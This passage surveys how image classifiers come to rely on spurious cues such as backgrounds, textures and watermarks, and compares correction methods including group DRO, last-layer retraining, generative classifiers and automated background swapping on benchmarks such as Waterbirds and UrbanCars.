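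Under mild conditions, in which the classifiers averaged at least 40% accuracy, this fifth of the pictures contained 67% of the failures on screens and 45% of those on prints. A random fifth would contain about 20%. The fifth on which the classifier was least confident before any alteration contained 58% and 36%. The corruptions therefore revealed some weaknesses that clean photographs did not, but more than half of the failures on prints were outside the selected fifth.

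## Training methods that reduce reliance on a cue

If a classifier fails because it relies on a spurious cue, training that breaks the link between the cue and the label should restore accuracy on test images where the link is broken. When such training works, it is evidence that the cue caused the failure. Training on randomised backgrounds, for instance, raised accuracy on ImageNet-9's random-class images by 18 points. This evidence depends on a good control, because a new method usually changes other things too, such as the influence of rare images. Noise augmentation, AutoAugment and adversarial training also change which cues a network uses, but none of them targets a particular spurious correlation.

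### Birds on land and water

Researchers compare many of these methods on Waterbirds. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced this dataset, which was made by pasting photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The table shows the number of training images in each group.

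| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The background matches the bird in 95% of the images. A ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way reached an average test accuracy of 97.3%, but only 60.0% on the group where it did worst. The average is still high because each group counts in proportion to its share of the training set.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained ResNet-50s on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird type. They also trained one on birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

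| Training images | Tested on land and water | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey background | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Strengthening the correlation from 50% to 100% cut worst-group accuracy by 53.5 points on land and water backgrounds, but by less than one point on grey backgrounds. This is strong evidence that the learned correlation caused the failure, and that the networks could still recognise the birds without misleading scenery.

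The last row suggests that a broken correlation does not explain every such loss. The network trained on grey backgrounds could not have learned from Waterbirds that ducks go with water, yet it lost 20 points when tested with real scenery. The scenery may have interfered with its processing of the bird, or the network may have kept associations from ImageNet, on which all these networks were first trained.

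### Minimising the largest group loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a group with 56 images has little influence. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max( L₁(θ), L₂(θ), …, Lₘ(θ) )

Here L_g is the average loss on group g, and θ is again the network's parameters. The largest group loss is the highest average loss possible on any mixture of the groups. Group DRO therefore prepares the classifier for any change in how often the cue and label agree, as long as the groups stay the same.

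Suppose training could produce three classifiers with the following invented losses, and that the background agrees with the label in 95% of the images.

| Classifier | Loss when they agree | Loss when they conflict | Ordinary average | Average with equal weights | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.069 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.105 | 0.235 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.205 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

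Ordinary training prefers A, which relies heavily on the background. Giving both groups equal weight favours B, and group DRO favours C.

The training program keeps a weight for each group. At each step, it multiplies the weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1 and 1.1, a step with η = 1 changes the weights to 0.27 and 0.73. The program then uses these weights to adjust the network's parameters, so the group with the higher loss has more influence.

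Group DRO does little if the network can memorise the training set, because every group's loss is then close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to tell blond hair from dark hair on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits whose training set contains few blond men. With the usual settings, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% under both ordinary training and group DRO.

Group DRO worked much better when the researchers stopped the network from memorising training images. On Waterbirds, they made the penalty on large weights 10,000 times as strong as usual, and group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.6%. The same penalty lowered the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training to 21.3%, because the network could no longer memorise the rare images and fitted the common ones at their expense.

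Small groups still had a larger gap between training and test accuracy. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of images in the group and C is a constant they tuned. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Adding the term raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

After a wider search over settings, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% for ordinary training, 88.0% for equal group weights and 91.4% for group DRO. Average accuracy fell from 97.0% with ordinary training to 95.1% with equal group weights and 93.5% with group DRO. Most of the gain in worst-group accuracy thus came from giving the rare groups more influence, which equal group weights also do. These figures are weaker evidence about the cause than the experiment that varied the correlation, because reweighting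 also gives more influence to waterbirds in general, the rarer class.

### Retraining only the last layer

The accuracy on grey backgrounds suggests that ordinary networks detect the bird but give the background too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with a method they call deep feature reweighting. They train a network normally, discard its last layer and freeze the rest. Then they collect a set of images in which all groups are equally common, ideally images the network has not trained on, and record the frozen layers' output for each one.

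The researchers train a new last layer to predict the label from these codes. The layer is a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in a code by a weight and adds up the results. A penalty sets many of the weights to zero. The researchers fit the layer ten times on different balanced samples and average the weights.

Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. The earlier layers had not changed, so their codes must already have contained enough information to classify most of the mismatched images.

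The networks could have learned to recognise birds from ImageNet before they saw Waterbirds, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch. Each training picture had a simple digit in the top half and a more complex image in the bottom half, much like those in Shah and colleagues' study of simplicity bias. When the digit always predicted the label, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new last layer could still recover the complex cue well if it was another digit or a piece of clothing.

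For cars and trucks, recovery came close to the best possible accuracy only when the digit was wrong in 1% or 5% of the training images. Networks can therefore learn a cue that barely affects their answers, but a simple enough shortcut that never fails in training can still keep them from learning a complex cue well.

Retraining only the last layer is much less effective when the cue is texture. Training a new last layer on the repainted pictures of Stylized-ImageNet raised a ResNet-50's shape bias only from 21% to 34%, compared with 81% when the whole network was trained on them. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.0% to 65.1%. The earlier layers evidently affect how much the network relies on texture, so retraining the last layer is "sufficient", as the paper's title puts it, only for some cues.

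### Choosing the label that best explains the image

Ordinary classifiers estimate the probability of each label given the image. A generative classifier estimates the probability of the image given each label and uses Bayes' rule to choose:

answer = the label y for which p(x | y) × p(y) is largest

Here p(y) is how common the label y is. To classify a picture of a bird on a lake, the model compares how probable the whole picture is under the label "waterbird" and under the label "landbird".

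An ordinary classifier can almost stop learning once it gets a low loss by using the lake in the background to identify a bird. A generative model also has to predict the beak and feathers, because they are part of the image. This discourages it from ignoring any cue, but it can still use the lake.

Much depends on how consistently each cue goes with the label. Let the bird's shape have an average value of +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, with a standard deviation of σ, and let the background match the label 90% of the time. A model that treats the two cues as independent adds up the evidence from each, measured as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

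evidence from a shape value s = 2s/σ²

evidence from the background = ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2

If σ is 0.15, a typical waterbird shape counts for 89, and the background hardly matters. If σ is 0.6, the same shape counts for 5.6. A less clear bird with s = 0.3 then counts for only 1.7, so a land background would outweigh it.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, found the same dependence in simulations with 1,026 inputs. When σ was 0.15, a linear generative classifier put almost no weight on the spurious cue after 16 training examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. When σ was 0.6, the generative classifier was less accurate than logistic regression both in-distribution and out-of-distribution.

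For images, Li and colleagues used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a picture given its label. To classify an image, they add random noise, have the model predict that noise under each possible label, and choose the label with the smallest average error. For Waterbirds, which has two labels, they used 100 noise samples per label, so each picture took 200 passes through the network. They describe this much computation as impractical at present.

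All classifiers were trained from scratch, and their settings were chosen by in-distribution accuracy, without using any information about the cue. The comparison networks were ResNets. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | In-distribution, ordinary | In-distribution, generative | Shifted test or worst group, ordinary | Shifted test or worst group, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 79.4 |
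| CelebA | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue from a new hospital) | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 35.8 |

The generative classifiers did better on every shifted test, but the way they use cues explains only part of this. On Waterbirds and FMoW, they follow the same trend as ordinary classifiers, so their higher worst-group accuracy is about what we would expect from their higher in-distribution accuracy. On CelebA, their worst-group accuracy is above the trend, but an ordinary network trained on both hair colours equally often reached 68.9%, almost the same as the generative classifier.

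The diffusion models also operated on images compressed by a network that had been pretrained on other data. When Li and colleagues replaced that network with a simple compression method fitted to each dataset, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%. This is still far above 32.2%, but more than a third of the gain had depended on the pretrained network. On Camelyon17, the simpler compression raised accuracy at the new hospital to 93.8%.

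### Swapping backgrounds automatically

Group DRO and last-layer retraining both need some images that break the correlation. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) make such images from data that contain none. For Waterbirds, one person spent just over four hours marking the bird in 287 images on a grid of 16 × 16 patches. A small network learned from these marks to separate birds from backgrounds in all the other training images.

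A second program fills the hole that each bird leaves. During training, the method resizes, shifts and rotates a bird and pastes it onto a background. It chooses the background by picking a class at random, then a random picture from that class. This makes water and land about equally common behind both kinds of bird, and nobody has to label the scenery.

Roder and Schweighofer trained ResNet-50s on all of Waterbirds, and again without the 240 mismatched images. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

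| Method | All training images | No mismatched images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Automated background swapping | over 92% | 92.2% |

When the training data had no mismatched images, the older methods did worse than ordinary training because the network had no group of examples from which to learn that the background could be misleading. Swapping backgrounds while keeping the same birds raised accuracy by almost 59 points, which is good evidence that the network's reliance on backgrounds had caused most of the failure. But resizing and rotating the birds also helped, so the swap may not account for the whole gain.

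In the swap, filling the hole with the image's average colour instead of realistic scenery lowered accuracy by only about two points. Marking too little of each bird lowered it much more, probably because parts of the bird then stay in the background and reveal the original label.

Waterbirds also suits this method unusually well because its test images are pasted composites too. The other two benchmarks Roder and Schweighofer used are also synthetic. On Spurious Vehicles, which they created, worst-group accuracy rose from 9.5% to 87.2%. On the hardest version of Spawrious, a set of computer-generated dog pictures, it rose only from 51.3% to 64.3%. They warn that the method cannot correct for texture or for any misleading cue on the object itself.

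### What each method has to know

Published results for these methods are hard to compare because the studies use different networks, data and information about the cue. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) used each of five methods to correct the same trained ResNet-18s. Most of their datasets had only 800 training images, including eight from each mismatched group, and 200 validation images, including two from each.

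Three methods tested alongside last-layer retraining and group DRO are based on explanations of what the network uses. P-ClArC finds a direction in the network's activations that corresponds to the cue and removes it. RR-ClArC instead penalises the network for responding to that direction. CFKD alters images until the classifier's prediction changes, and a teacher then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it has not, CFKD adds the altered image to the training set with its original label.

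The table gives the average of the four group accuracies, in per cent, for some of the tests. In the second Camelyon17 row, only one of the two classes was strongly linked to a hospital.

| Dataset and cue | Uncorrected | Last layer | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured squares, background brightness | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Blond hair, gender | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
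| Camelyon17, hospital | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Camelyon17, hospital linked to one class | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Ovarian follicles, size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD had the highest score in six of the nine tests, but it used a better source of information than the other methods. Its teacher, used in place of a human expert, was a network trained on balanced data. Bender also appears to have helped develop CFKD.

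The conditions were particularly bad for last-layer retraining. To keep the data equal, Delzer and Bender gave it no new images, so in most tests it had to learn from 32 images that the network had already trained on. The network often classified all of these correctly, so there was almost no loss to change the last layer. Retraining gained ten points on the follicle images, where each group had 93 images and the network still misclassified some of them. Group DRO was at a similar disadvantage because the researchers applied it to networks that had already finished ordinary training.

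These results are therefore weak evidence of how the methods rank when data are plentiful. They show that a correction can fail because too few images contradict the cue, even when someone has identified the cue correctly. Each mismatched group also had only two validation images, too few to choose good settings reliably.

The methods differ most in what someone has to know before using them:

| Method | Information it needs |
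|---|---|
| Group DRO | The cue's value in every training image |
| Last-layer retraining | The cue's value in enough images to build a balanced set |
| P-ClArC and RR-ClArC | The cue's value in a representative sample |
| Automated background swapping | That the cue is in the background, and the object's position in a few hundred images |
| CFKD | No cue labels, but a teacher who can label altered images |
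| Generative classifier | Nothing about the cue |

The methods in the first four rows help only against a cue, or a type of cue, that someone has named beforehand. Delzer and Bender tried to find cues automatically by grouping images according to which regions had influenced the network. This worked well when the cue was the brightness of a plain background but failed completely when it was gender. When the cue was a watermark on portraits, only 20% of the images assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there. Sometimes the program picked out a different pattern, such as a black bar across a few tissue images.

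Some methods that seem not to need group labels still depend on them. Just Train Twice trains a network, finds the images it misclassifies, and trains a second network on data in which those images appear more often. In the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds, almost 12 points above ordinary training, but its developers had used group labels to choose the settings. Li and colleagues chose the settings without group labels and gained less than one point over ordinary training. They also trained from scratch, so the lack of group labels may not explain the whole difference.

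If a model follows written instructions, the prompt can name the cue to ignore. Roder and Schweighofer instructed Qwen3-VL, a multimodal model, to ignore the background, and it reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.6% on Waterbirds without further training. Its accuracy was much lower without that instruction.

### Watermarks and the trade-off between shortcuts

Naming one cue may not be enough, because photographs contain many. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* introduced ImageNet-W in 2023 to test for a cue that researchers had long overlooked. Many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. ImageNet-W adds a similar transparent watermark to the validation images. The objects remain easy to recognise, but many classifiers become less accurate and predict "carton" more often.

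The name of the paper refers to its other main finding, that suppressing one shortcut can increase a network's reliance on another. The linear classifier for cows and camels shows how this can happen. Let b be the background and c a second object, such as a fence for cows, and let both usually agree with the label:

score = w₁s + w₂b + w₃c

Suppose, as before, that the shape strength of the least clear animal is 0.2 when both cues agree with the label, and 1 when either conflicts. The max-margin weights are then 1.67 for shape and 0.33 for each spurious cue. Balancing the backgrounds, so that unclear animals appear equally often on grass and sand, reduces the background's weight to zero. But the second object's weight doubles to 0.67, because the classifier still relies on a spurious cue for the unclear animals. The table shows the classifier's scores for an unclear cow, where a positive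 score is correct.

| Surroundings of the cow | Before balancing | After balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong background, usual object | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Usual background, wrong object | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Wrong background, wrong object | −0.33 | −0.33 |

Balancing the backgrounds made the classifier less likely to fail when the background is misleading, but it caused new errors when the second object is misleading. A test that changes only the background would show the improvement but not the new errors.

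UrbanCars, from the same 2023 paper, can be used to measure this in real networks. The task is to tell city cars from country cars, and in training both the background and a second object usually match the car. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) compares several methods on UrbanCars. The last three columns of the table give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when one or both cues conflict with the label.

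| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.5% | −8.3 | −10.1 | −61.4 |
| Sebra | 91.9% | −3.8 | −14.8 | −23.2 |
| ShortcutProbe | 94.3% | −3.1 | −3.3 | −2.9 |
| Peel, with a list written by hand | 97.3% | −0.5 | −2.1 | +0.5 |

With ordinary training, the loss when both cues are wrong is more than three times the sum of the losses when each cue alone is wrong. Each cue can make up for the other, as in the first column of the cow example, so an experiment that breaks one cue at a time can greatly underestimate how much a network relies on the two together.

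Sebra, which uses no cue labels, may show the trade-off. It roughly halved the drop in accuracy caused by a wrong background, but the drop caused by a wrong object grew by almost five points. That increase could be chance, because the latter figure had a standard deviation of eight points over the three training runs. When both cues were wrong, Sebra reduced the drop by 38 points, so it is a clear improvement overall even if the trade-off is real.

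Roder and Schweighofer found a larger effect when they added strong general-purpose augmentation to ordinary training, blending images together, pasting pieces of one into another and changing the colours. On Waterbirds without mismatched images, worst-group accuracy fell from 33.4% to 15.9%, although validation accuracy stayed about the same. They suspect that the augmentation made the network rely even more on backgrounds, but did not test this. If they are right, the augmentation had a similar effect to L2 adversarial training, which also increased reliance on backgrounds.

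The effects of shortcuts do not always add up, and one shortcut does not always replace another. *MiMu* (2025) trained networks on versions of ImageNet-9 with misleading backgrounds, watermarks or both, and found that the networks relied strongly on backgrounds and only weakly on watermarks. With both shortcuts present, performance was often between the results for each one alone.

A method can reduce reliance on one shortcut without increasing reliance on another. ShortcutProbe and Peel reduced all three accuracy losses on UrbanCars, and Peel lowered in-distribution accuracy by only 1.2 points. But the version of Peel in the table started from a hand-written list, while ShortcutProbe used only the class labels of the validation images. ShortcutProbe raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 88.5%, compared with 94.1% for Peel, while lowering in-distribution accuracy by 4.2 points.
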